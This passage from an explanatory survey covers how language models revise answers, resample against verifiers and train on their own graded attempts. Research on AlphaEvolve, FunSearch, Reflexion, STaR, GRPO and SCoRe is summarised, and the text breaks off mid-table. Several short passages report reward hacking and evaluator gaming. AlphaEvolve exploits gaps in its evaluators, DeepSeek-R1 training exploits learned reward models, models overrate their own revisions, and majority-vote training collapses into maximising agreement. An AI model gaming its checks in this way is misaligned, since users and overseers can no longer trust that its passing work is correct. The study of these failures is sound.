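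Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest initial scores of the models that Stav and colleagues tested on SAT and BBEH. It improved from 97% to 100% on SAT and from 80.9% to 82.3% on the BBEH questions without multiple choice. More recent models may behave differently, although the formula suggests that revision will help less as first answers improve. Unaided revision currently seems most useful for models that still make many errors and for tasks with explicit rules.

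### Repeating the request

DeVilling (2025), in *The Mirror Loop*, asked three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) to keep improving their answers over ten rounds. The 144 sequences covered arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. Without outside help, the average change to the text per round fell by 55%, from 0.193 to 0.087 on a scale where 0 means no change. Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed flat or fell slightly. In other runs, DeVilling added one outside check, such as a calculation or a fact, at the third round, and the amount of change then rebounded by 28%.

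DeVilling concludes that a model without new evidence mostly rephrases itself. The accuracy results support this, but the amount of change is a poor measure of progress, because a correct answer should stop changing. The models were also instructed not to add new information, which would discourage substantial revision.

A model's repeated edits can also settle on a better version of a text. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 edit 50 published research abstracts ten times each. At the default settings, the text had nearly stopped changing after an average of 2.4 rounds. A Gemini model compared versions of ten abstracts and preferred the tenth revision to both the original and the first revision every time. No human readers took part, so the result may partly reflect Gemini's own preferences. Polishing a finished abstract is also a much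 easier task for a model than finding an error in a proof, because the technical content is already there.

*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) is more favourable to repeated revision in reasoning. Several small models kept correcting wrong answers over successive rounds while making relatively few right ones wrong. An explicit criticism step helped the weaker models most.

### Models overrate their own revisions

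One apparent safeguard is to let the model score both versions and keep the revision only if its score is higher. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, tested this with six models. In one example, GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about mice that used to have diabetes and no longer do. It wrote instead about "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". On a scale where 0 is perfect and −25 is the worst score, the ratings were:

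| Version | Human rating | GPT-4's rating |
|---|---|---|
| First translation | −11 | −11 |
| First revision | −12 | −10 |
| Second revision | −11 | 0 |

The second revision still described non-diabetic rats developing diabetes, but GPT-4 now rated it perfect. Across 50 translations, GPT-4's average overestimate of their quality grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points over ten rounds. The human rater, a graduate student, found no measurable improvement.

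Xu and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards the model's own text. In their experiments, larger models and accurate outside feedback reduced the bias. The models were from 2023 and early 2024, so the size of the effect may have changed. The rule for accepting revisions probably also contributed, because keeping whichever version scores higher tends to favour overrated versions when any evaluator makes mistakes.

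### Choosing whether and how to revise

A builder can test revision on a sample of questions with known answers, count how many wrong answers it corrects and how many correct answers it spoils, and use the formula to see whether revision helps overall. For a fair comparison, the builder should use the same number of model calls to generate independent answers and take a majority vote. As with the generation-verification gap, a small difference may be due to chance, and the builder should repeat the test whenever the model, task or prompt wording changes.

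The first prompt should include every requirement the user already knows. If a legal memo must state the deadline for returning a tenant's deposit, the first prompt should say so. A request for revision should then name what to check. In the experiments by Madaan and colleagues, ChatGPT scored 43.2 on sentiment reversal with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 when it revised without feedback.

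Asking more forcefully for a change tends to make answers worse. Zhang tried five revision instructions with 11 models on BoolQ, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it least, while stronger encouragement to switch added more new errors than corrections. For arithmetic, Zhang also used a cautious instruction about the previous answer: "Keep it unless you can identify a concrete arithmetic or constraint contradiction." But caution can make the extra call useless. In a GSM8K run where OLMo-3-7B kept its first answer by default, it had 533 right answers before and after revision, with no corrections or new errors.

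Asking the model to restate a reasoning problem before answering again may help. Rahmani and colleagues had models list the important quantities, the constraints and the type of problem, and then write a new solution. Average accuracy rose from 73% to 78% for o3-mini and from 69% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1. Both models had lost accuracy with Self-Refine.

One or two rounds are a sensible default. In Self-Refine's task with the given words, average scores rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 over three rounds, so the first round produced more than half of the gain. Hammar and colleagues found little improvement after the third or fourth round of code revision. For prose, Wu and colleagues suggest stopping when two successive rounds each change less than 2% of the text, measured by edit distance, and change the word count by less than 3%. This saves money, but the text can also stop changing when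 the answer is wrong.

A builder should keep the model's first answers if its initial accuracy is above the break-even point. With enough labelled examples, the builder can also train a small classifier to decide which answers to revise, using signals such as the model's confidence. In Zhang's tests, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% on BoolQ when it kept every first answer, 72.3% when it revised them all and 86.0% with a classifier. On Corr2Cause, however, Qwen3-Coder-30B scored 56.1% with a classifier, compared with 83.7% when it revised every answer. Zhang calls the classifier results exploratory.

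For essays and other work without an answer key, the builder should save the first version. A person, or a judge model from another family, can then compare it with the revision without knowing which is which.

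## Revising answers against an outside check

A model that revises its answer unaided tends to miss its own faults, but it can fix many of them once something points them out. Running a program, consulting an answer key or checking a proof can all supply that missing information. A builder can use an outside check in three ways without changing the generator's weights:

- The loop can throw away rejected answers and draw new ones until one passes.
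- It can return the verifier's objections to the generator, which then revises its answer.
- It can keep a population of programs and ask the generator for variations on those with the best scores.

For the median function, the programmer could request fresh versions until one passed all five tests, or paste the failed tests into the next prompt. If speed also mattered, the programmer could keep the fastest correct versions and ask for new ones based on them.

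### Drawing answers until one passes

In resampling, every attempt starts from the original task, and nothing from a failed attempt enters the next prompt. This can still work well, because a model that solves a problem in one attempt out of 20 has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. But a verifier also has to identify the correct answer, and most verifiers sometimes accept a wrong one (a false positive).

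Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, argue that false positives put a ceiling on accuracy that more samples cannot raise. Let p be the chance that a single attempt is correct, and let f be the false-positive rate, the chance that a wrong answer passes. If correct answers always pass, an attempt can end in three ways:

| Outcome of one attempt | Probability |
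|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | p |
| Wrong but accepted | (1 − p)f |
| Wrong and rejected | (1 − p)(1 − f) |

After a rejection, the loop draws again with the same probabilities. Rejections therefore make the loop run longer but don't affect the mix of answers that it finally accepts. The share of accepted answers that are correct is:

accuracy = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones (f = 10%). If 30% of the model's attempts are correct (p = 30%), the accuracy of the accepted answers is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.07), or 81%. If p is 5%, it is only 34%. Out of 1,000 attempts by this weaker model, 50 are correct and 95 of the 950 wrong ones pass, so only 50 of the 145 accepted answers are correct. Drawing more attempts would not change that proportion. To reach 90% accuracy with this model, the builder would need a verifier that accepts only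 about 0.6% of wrong answers.

The formula applies to one problem, or to many problems of equal difficulty. When difficulty varies, accepted answers get worse as the loop goes on, because the easy problems pass early and the hard ones remain. Stroebl and colleagues model this with values they observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a collection of short programming exercises. The model solves 58% of the tasks with probability 87% per attempt and the other 42% with probability 13%, and a quarter of wrong answers pass. These values imply:

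| Attempt | Chance that the task is a hard one | Chance that an accepted answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 84% |
| Second | 83% | 58% |
| Third | 97% | 42% |

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the loop should give up after two attempts, even if attempts use no resources.

Stroebl and colleagues tested this on HumanEval and a similar collection, MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to judge whether the code was correct. One function was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

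Among answers that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. Many of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write more fragile code. That may be true, but the formula predicts a similar pattern even if wrong answers from all models are equally likely to pass, because a lower p means more wrong answers to filter.

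They then scored the outcomes, with one point for a correct answer, none for giving up, and a penalty of zero to eight points for a false positive. With a four-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. If the penalty was high enough, the best policy was not to use the model at all. The false positives also tended to be less readable and to follow naming instructions less often.

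The exact limits come from older models and short exercises, and they varied between model families, but the ceiling applies to any loop that resamples against an imperfect verifier. People also wrote the tests in these experiments, while a programmer with a new task often has none and may ask the model to write them.

### Keeping notes on failed attempts

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop in which a generator makes an attempt, an evaluator judges it, and a language model writes a short note on what went wrong. The prompt for the next attempt includes the most recent notes, usually one to three. In one task, an agent in a text-based house had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up a mug, went to the wrong desk and failed. It noted that it should have looked for the lamp first, and that the lamp was on desk 1. It succeeded on the next trial.

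The evaluator differed from task to task, and so did the people or models behind it:

| Task | Evaluator | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text game | The game signals success, and a rule flags repeated actions and attempts of more than 30 actions | The game's designers, and the researchers, who wrote the rule |
| Questions about Wikipedia articles | An exact match with the answer key | The people who built the dataset |
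| Programming exercises | Up to six tests | The model itself |

With the hand-written rule, the agent completed 130 of the 134 household tasks over 12 trials, 22 percentage points better than a strong baseline without notes. On the Wikipedia questions, the improvement was 20 points. However, the loop used the answer key to choose which questions to retry, and Huang and colleagues objected to this kind of help in studies of self-correction.

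The programming results are more informative about ordinary use, since the model wrote its own tests:

| Exercises | GPT-4, one attempt | With Reflexion | Correct among answers that passed the model's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% | 99% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60.0% | 68.0% | 87% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% | 84% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% | 84% |

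Shinn and colleagues attribute the loss on MBPP in Python to false positives, since 16.3% of the answers that passed the model's tests there were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval in Python. (These percentages are shares of accepted answers, unlike f, which is a share of wrong answers.) But the share was about the same on the Rust version of MBPP, where the score rose. Much of the difference is probably due to starting accuracy, which was 71% in Rust and 80% in Python, while 84% of the answers that passed the tests were correct in both languages. In addition, 59% of the Python MBPP answers that failed the model's tests were already correct, and revising those could only do harm.

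Shinn and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with parts of the loop removed, using the 50 hardest Rust exercises. It scored 60% with a single attempt, 52% when it wrote notes without running tests, 60% when it ran tests without writing notes, and 68% with both. The scores of 52% and 68% each differ from the single-attempt score by only four exercises, but they fit the other evidence that unaided criticism often damages correct answers. The results also suggest that a failed test is less useful when the model doesn't first work out why it failed. A model can also receive an accurate error report and still attribute the error to the wrong part of its program, according to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of feedback in words by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026).

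Reflexion's notes don't help every model or task. A small open model, starchat-beta, scored 26% on HumanEval with and without Reflexion. In a simulated online shop, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent was not improving and its notes were unhelpful. They concluded that the method works poorly on tasks that require widely varied attempts.

### Training a verifier to find the flaw

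Many hard problems have no test program, so the verifier has to be a language model, either a different one or another copy of the generator. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, found that an untrained verifier scored the generator's answers higher over successive rounds of revision, even though the answers were no more often correct.

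A model that cannot find the flaw in a solution can often find it when it also receives a correct solution, because it then only needs to compare the two. Wu and Raghunathan used this to train a verifier, with two copies of Qwen3-8B as teacher and student. The teacher received the problem, an attempted solution and a reference solution, while the student received only the problem and the attempt. Both judged whether the attempt was correct and wrote feedback, and the researchers trained the student to give the feedback that the teacher would give.

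If x is the problem, y the attempt and y* the reference solution, training minimises

E[ D( V_θ(· | x, y) ‖ V*(· | x, y, y*) ) ] + λ · L_verdict

where V_θ is the student, V* is the teacher, and D measures how far apart their probabilities are for the same feedback. The second term rewards the student for correctly accepting or rejecting the attempt, and λ sets its weight. The student learns from feedback that it has written itself. When Wu and Raghunathan had it copy finished examples of the teacher's feedback instead, the loop did not improve. Training it only to give correct verdicts helped slightly.

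They tested the verifier on problems that Qwen3-8B rarely or never solved. The "hardest" group contained those it had failed in all 32 trial attempts, and the "hard" group those it had solved less than 20% of the time. The generator could revise for up to 20 rounds, and its weights stayed frozen. The results on science questions were:

| Generator and verifier | Hardest | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no verifier | 1.5% | 11.5% |
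| Qwen3-8B, untrained verifier | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-trained verifier | 21.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, no verifier | 8.9% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, no verifier | 8.0% | 23.6% |

The small model with a trained verifier beat a model about 30 times its size, although only the small model revised its answers, up to 20 times. The gains in mathematics were smaller. On hard problems, the score rose from 20.6% with an untrained verifier to 27.4% with the trained one. On the hardest problems, it was 5.5%.

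The trained verifier helped partly by accepting fewer wrong answers. When Wu and Raghunathan compared verifiers with the same acceptance rate, three to five times as many of the solutions accepted by the trained verifier were correct. Its feedback was also more useful. To measure the effect of feedback separately, they gave the loop perfect verdicts and varied only the text. On hard mathematics problems, feedback from an untrained verifier raised scores by 5.2 points compared with only saying that the solution seemed wrong, and feedback from the trained verifier added another 3.2 points.

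Revision usually used computation more efficiently than resampling did. The exception was a generator already trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check rewards correct attempts. That training had rewarded only first answers, and the model had never learned to use feedback.

Wu and Raghunathan then trained this generator inside the loop. It wrote an answer, revised it after feedback from the verifier, and received a reward if the final answer was correct. Only the generator's weights changed. Although the reward depended on the final answer, first answers also improved, from 10.7% to 14.7% correct on the hardest mathematics problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard ones. The same number of extra steps of the earlier training produced no gain. After revising with the verifier's feedback, the new generator answered 27.3% of the hardest problems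 correctly, compared with 16.1% for the generator given more of the earlier training.

Someone still has to supply reference solutions to train this verifier, although it doesn't need them afterwards. Wu and Raghunathan also tried a version without reference solutions, in which the generator criticised its own answers during training. On the two groups of problems together, the share of first answers that were correct rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, nearly as high as the 31.2% with the trained verifier. After 20 rounds of revision, the gap was wider, with 39.4% correct compared with 43.3% for the trained verifier. This version still needed known final answers to calculate the reward.

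These were small open models working on problems with definite answers. Wu and Raghunathan leave open whether the method works for larger models, code or open-ended reasoning. An essay can be written well in many ways, so comparing essays with one reference might teach the verifier to penalise any that differ from it.

### Evolving programs under a score

A numerical score shows which of two failed attempts is closer to success, which a pass-or-fail check cannot do, and a loop can also use it to improve on answers that are already correct. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, uses scores to improve a population of programs. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied it to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points one can choose from a grid without any three lying on a line.

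The points are lists of the numbers 0, 1 and 2, and three different points lie on a line if their sum in every position is a multiple of 3. A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line. In two dimensions, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Adding (2,2) would break the rule, since (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) add up to (3,3). A program can quickly check whether a set follows the rule, even in eight dimensions, where there are 6,561 points, but there are far too many possible sets to check one by one.

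The researchers wrote the evaluator, a function that returned the size of the set. They also wrote the skeleton of a program that adds points one at a time and skips any point that would break the rule. The language model only had to write the function that decides which points to try first. The loop then ran as follows:

1. The system picks two earlier programs, favouring high scores and short code, and puts them in a prompt in order of score.
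2. The model writes a new version.
3. The evaluator runs it, discards it if it fails or takes too long, and otherwise stores it with its score.
4. Every four hours, the system clears the worst half of several separate populations and restarts each with a good program from one of the others.

The separate populations keep the search from settling on one mediocre idea. After about a million samples from a frozen model, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known. Only four of 140 runs found it. So many attempts make sense here because every set the evaluator scores is a real cap set. With no false positives, further attempts can't lead it to accept a wrong answer, which would otherwise limit how much resampling helps.

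People also improved the search by reading its results. While working on a related structure, Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that one of the programs treated groups of coordinates symmetrically. They restricted the next search to symmetric solutions, which raised the lower bound from 2.2184 to 2.2202 for how fast cap sets grow with dimension, compared with 2.2180 before FunSearch. They report that the method works best with a fast evaluator, a score that reflects partial improvement and a skeleton with one part left to fill in. They considered theorem proving outside its scope because it was unclear how to score an unfinished proof.

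AlphaEvolve, its successor, can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines, and thousands of samples are often enough. Users still normally write the evaluator. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system matched the best known solutions on roughly 75% of more than 50 open mathematical problems and improved on them in 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. The number of multiplications is only a proxy for speed, because other operations also take time. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a later version that also works with ordinary fractions, but it needs 204 additions, subtractions and scalings in addition to the multiplications.

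Google itself uses some of the programs AlphaEvolve has written. One scheduling rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources, and a faster matrix routine cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's programs, so the system has slightly sped up the training of the models it relies on. By May 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported uses in genomics, electricity grids and chip design, and a caching rule that took two days to find instead of months of human work.

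In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. People usually needed a few hours at most to prepare a problem. For one problem, the cheapest way to beat the published record cost a few dollars in model calls. But experts in a problem always got much better results than other users, and a hint could help a lot. In one search for small sets with a certain geometric property, AlphaEvolve stopped improving well short of the best known construction. When the researchers told it what size was possible, without explaining how to achieve it, it eventually found several sets of that size.

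Scores need careful design even in mathematics. One problem was to find how many equal cylinders can all touch one another. Counting the touching pairs would give no credit for a near miss, so Georgiev and colleagues scored the distances between cylinders, which made the search faster and more successful. In other problems, AlphaEvolve exploited gaps in the evaluator. For example, if a function had to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checked only certain points, a program could pass with a function that was negative between them. An evolutionary search is particularly likely to find such gaps, because a program that exploits one gets a high score and is then used as a basis for later programs.

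Writing the evaluator can take much longer when the goal is less clear at the start. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed experts using AlphaEvolve and found that they spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led to valid solutions. They often learned what they had left out only when they saw a high-scoring program they didn't want. The mathematicians could prepare their problems faster, probably because most of those problems already came with a quantity to maximize or minimize.

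### Proof checkers

Machine-checked mathematics is the strongest case for revision against an outside check, because a proof can cover every input, while a program's tests cover only some. The proof assistant Lean accepts a proof only if its kernel, a small program that people have good reason to trust, confirms every step. In their MIT lecture notes *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain that the proof can come from an untrusted source, which makes the system well suited to AI. A model can try thousands of proofs and use the error messages to revise them, and Lean will almost never accept an incorrect proof of the formal statement.

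This matters to mathematicians because nobody can personally check every result they rely on. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck" and describes how Lean lets strangers contribute parts of a proof without checking one another's work by hand.

General-purpose models became much better at writing such proofs in 2026. In the March talk *Lean*, the system's creator, de Moura (2026), described how an AI with no special training in theorem proving translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The translation passed its tests, and the AI then proved the code correct for every possible input. In another talk in May, de Moura said that the mathematicians Alexeev and Mixon had resolved a problem with a $1,000 prize and used ChatGPT to write the Lean proof.

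Georgiev and colleagues combined AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary search, with a proof checker. AlphaEvolve found a general construction for sets that contain a line in every direction in a space with finitely many points. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, derived a formula for their size and a proof, which AlphaProof turned into Lean code. The full process worked in three dimensions, but in four and five the proofs were too difficult for AlphaProof, and the researchers had to check them by hand.

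A proof checker can catch mistakes only in a formalised argument, and people still have to decide whether the formal statement means what the author intended. Suppose the programmer wants a proof that the median function is correct and defines the median as a number such that at least half of the list is no larger than it and at least half is no smaller. This definition rules out the answer of 1 for [9, 1, 5], but for [1, 2, 3, 4] it allows any number from 2 to 3. Lean would accept a proof that a function that sorts the list and returns 3 meets the definition, although the programmer wanted 2.5. Someone has to try the definition on a few examples or compare it with the intended meaning to find the mistake, since more proofs would not reveal it.

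A reader can therefore skip the details of a checked proof but has to read the theorem and every definition it depends on. This may take a minute for a short statement about whole numbers, but a result that relies on several new definitions may require an expert in the field. Theorems about software need the same careful reading. A theorem that decompressing a file always restores the original would be valuable, but it wouldn't show that the program makes files smaller, because it would also hold for a program that left every file at its full size.

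A proof checker also doesn't test whether a theorem is new or interesting, or whether the paper credits earlier work. In August 2026, Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company took responsibility for the correctness of its results. The mathematician Fournier-Facio argued that OpenAI should meet the same academic standards as other researchers, now that it was "fully participating in high-level research".

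## Training a model on its own graded attempts

A builder can use the grades on a model's answers to update its weights, so that its first attempt succeeds more often. Sampling answers until one passes a check leaves the weights unchanged.

### Keeping the attempts that reach the right answer

The simplest recipe needs questions with known final answers, but almost no worked solutions. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, described the following loop:

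1. Show the model about ten worked examples and ask it to reason through every question in the training set.
2. Keep the reasoning that ends in the right answer.
3. For each question the model missed, reveal the answer as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads to it. Keep this too if it reaches the answer.
4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept, with the hints removed, which adjusts the weights to make those texts more probable.
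5. Repeat, using the new model to write the next set of attempts.

Without the hints, the loop eventually stalls, because questions the model never answers correctly add nothing to the training data. For example, a model that missed the question of where people put their grapes just before checking out may still be able to explain why "grocery cart" is right once it sees the answer.

Zelikman and colleagues tested the loop on GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters that at first added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. After 16 rounds, it got 89.5% of sums of up to five digits right, compared with 76.3% for a version trained on answers without reasoning. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, it scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times its size.

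The filter checks only the final answer. Each common-sense question has five options, so a blind guess passes a fifth of the time, and STaR then trains the model on whatever reasoning came before the guess. Hints probably add to the problem, since a model given the answer can make up a justification for it. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that this kind of training often damages calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. This is unsurprising, since the model is trained only on attempts that reached the correct answer.

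STaR also throws away the wrong attempts. V-STaR, one of the many successors that *RL-STaR* (2024) lists, uses them to train a separate verifier, and reinforcement learning uses them to train the generator.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes attempts that pass an automatic check more likely and the others less likely. A reward is more useful when compared with a baseline, the reward the model usually gets on that problem, because the model has little to learn from solving a problem it always solves. Older methods trained a second model to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which takes less computation. It samples several attempts at the same question and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average.

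If the attempts receive rewards r₁, …, r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, two are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The same calculation gives:

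| Correct attempts out of eight | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare success and strongly discourages a rare failure. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The formula then divides zero by zero, so in practice implementations set the advantage to zero. A model that solves a problem once in 20 tries will fail all eight attempts 66% of the time, so builders look for questions of moderate difficulty or sample larger groups.

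The training step then adjusts the weights to maximise, on average over the attempts,

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

Here ρᵢ is the attempt's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The clip function keeps this ratio within a range set by ε. With ε = 0.2, making a correct attempt more than 20% more likely adds nothing further to the objective, which stops one lucky group from changing the model too much. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

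DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a base model on its own graded attempts without first showing it any worked solutions. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. A program compared mathematical answers with the answer key and ran code against tests. The reward gave equal weight to correctness and to format, meaning whether the model had put its reasoning and its answer between the right markers. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%.

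The model's responses grew longer during training, and it began to re-examine its own steps without instructions on how to reason. Its use of the word "wait" also increased suddenly. It mixed English and Chinese within a solution because the reward didn't measure readability. For the released model, DeepSeek-AI added thousands of example conversations and a reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered performance.

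DeepSeek-AI used learned reward models for general requests with no answer key, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. It did not use them for reasoning, because it had found that the model being trained learned to exploit them during long training.

### Training a model to correct itself

Training on first answers does not necessarily teach a model to revise them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Gemini 1.5 Flash this way on competition mathematics. Its first answers were 61.8% correct, but accuracy fell to 59.4% when it could revise them.

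Fine-tuning on examples of successful revision did not work well either. The examples contained the original model's mistakes, and the trained model made different ones. The models also learned to change little or nothing. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second answer fixes the mismatch, but a model can still learn not to revise, because writing the best possible first answer and repeating it scores as well in training as learning to revise.

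Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward only for its second answer, with a heavy penalty for changing how it writes the first. It can only improve by learning to revise. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus:

bonus = α(r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With α = 2 (an invented value), turning a wrong answer into a right one earns a bonus of 2, and spoiling a right one costs 2. Keeping a right answer earns no bonus. Here are the results for one round of revision without outside help, with the last two columns as shares of all problems:

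| Training | First answer correct | Second answer correct | Wrong became right | Right became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Fine-tuning on successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right answers left alone | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Revision improved mostly because the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems that revision corrected rose by only 1.2 points, although the model also had fewer wrong answers to correct. The gain from revision fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 without the first stage, and to 2.6 without the bonus.

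If α is above 1 and the rewards are added, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns more than two right answers, so the bonus could encourage a poor first attempt. This doesn't seem to have happened in mathematics, where first answers improved. On a set of programming exercises, the accuracy of first answers fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, while that of second answers rose from 56.7% to 64.6%.

After SCoRe training, revising answers also helped more than using the same compute for additional independent answers, which is often not true of revision by prompting. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote among independent answers added 7.4 points, while writing 16 answers, revising each once and then voting added 10.5. The model needs an answer checker during training but not afterwards.

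However, training a model to revise its answers does not necessarily help it defend correct ones. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) retrained two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, with SCoRe and then had other models argue against their answers. SCoRe made the answers more accurate, but the models still gave up correct answers about as often as they had without it. Before SCoRe training, when Qwen3-8B was right and its challenger was wrong, it ended on the right answer only 53% of the time.

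### Rewards without an answer key

All of these methods need known answers or tests. Researchers have tried to replace those answers and tests with the grades a model gives its own attempts, its most common answer or its confidence.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues first trained Llama 2 70B on human-written examples of replying and grading. The model then wrote several replies to each request and graded them out of five. The researchers trained it to prefer its highest-graded reply to its lowest-graded one, then repeated the process with the new model as both writer and judge. Over two rounds, the share of its replies that an automatic judge preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. The replies also more than doubled in length, and automatic judges tend to favour long replies, so some of the gain may not be real.

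Majority-vote rewards suit questions with short answers. The model answers a question many times, and every attempt that matches the most common answer earns a reward. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this method to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME questions without the correct answers, and its accuracy on those questions rose from about 13% to 40%.

The vote can also train a model to be wrong. Suppose five of eight attempts answer 12, two answer 15 and one answers 9. By the GRPO formula, each of the five majority attempts gets +0.77 and each of the other three gets −1.29. If the correct answer is 15, training pushes the model away from the correct answer. A model that gives the same answer to every question would also match the majority every time. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found that after long training on such rewards,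 the model's performance suddenly collapsed as it learned to maximise agreement instead of accuracy.

Intuitor, a third method, rewards the model for being confident in what it writes. All three signals cost much less than expert labels, but none distinguishes a confident mistake from a correct answer.

### Sharpening

It may seem strange that a model can learn anything from its own opinion. No new information enters the loop, and a theorem in information theory, the data-processing inequality, implies that processing information cannot add to it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, propose that such training makes existing knowledge easier to use. A model may be able to recognise a good response that it rarely writes. They call it sharpening when training shifts the model towards the responses it already rates highly:

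π̂(x) ≈ the response y with the highest r_self(y | x)

Here π̂ is the trained model, x is the request and r_self is the model's own score for a response. The score could be a grade it gives as a judge, a measure of confidence or, in the simplest case, the logarithm of the probability that the original model π would write that response. Reinforcement learning with a penalty β for drifting from the original model then has an exact solution:

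π*(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · exp(r_self(y | x)/β) = π(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

So training raises each probability to a power and rescales the results to add up to one. For a question with only three possible responses, this gives:

| Response | Before | β = 1 (squared) | β = 1/3 (fourth power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 66% | 87% |
| B | 30% | 24% | 11% |
| C | 20% | 11% | 2% |

Without anyone checking an answer, this training raises accuracy from 50% to 87% if A is correct, but lowers it from 30% to 11% if B is correct. Sharpening therefore works to the extent that the model gives better responses higher scores. In tests on several models and reasoning tasks, Huang, Block and colleagues found that drawing 50 responses and keeping the most probable one often beat ordinary generation, and that fine-tuning on the chosen responses could build the gain into the model's weights.

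### How close it comes to training with labels

In June 2026, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, compared a model's own verdicts with true labels. They used logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, where the solver has to work out who is who. The model wrote several solutions, judged each one repeatedly and discarded those on which its verdicts were too divided. It then trained to prefer the accepted solutions to the rejected ones. In a comparison run, an answer key decided which solutions to accept. The results for Gemma 3 4B were:

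| | Graded by the model | Graded with true labels |
|---|---|---|
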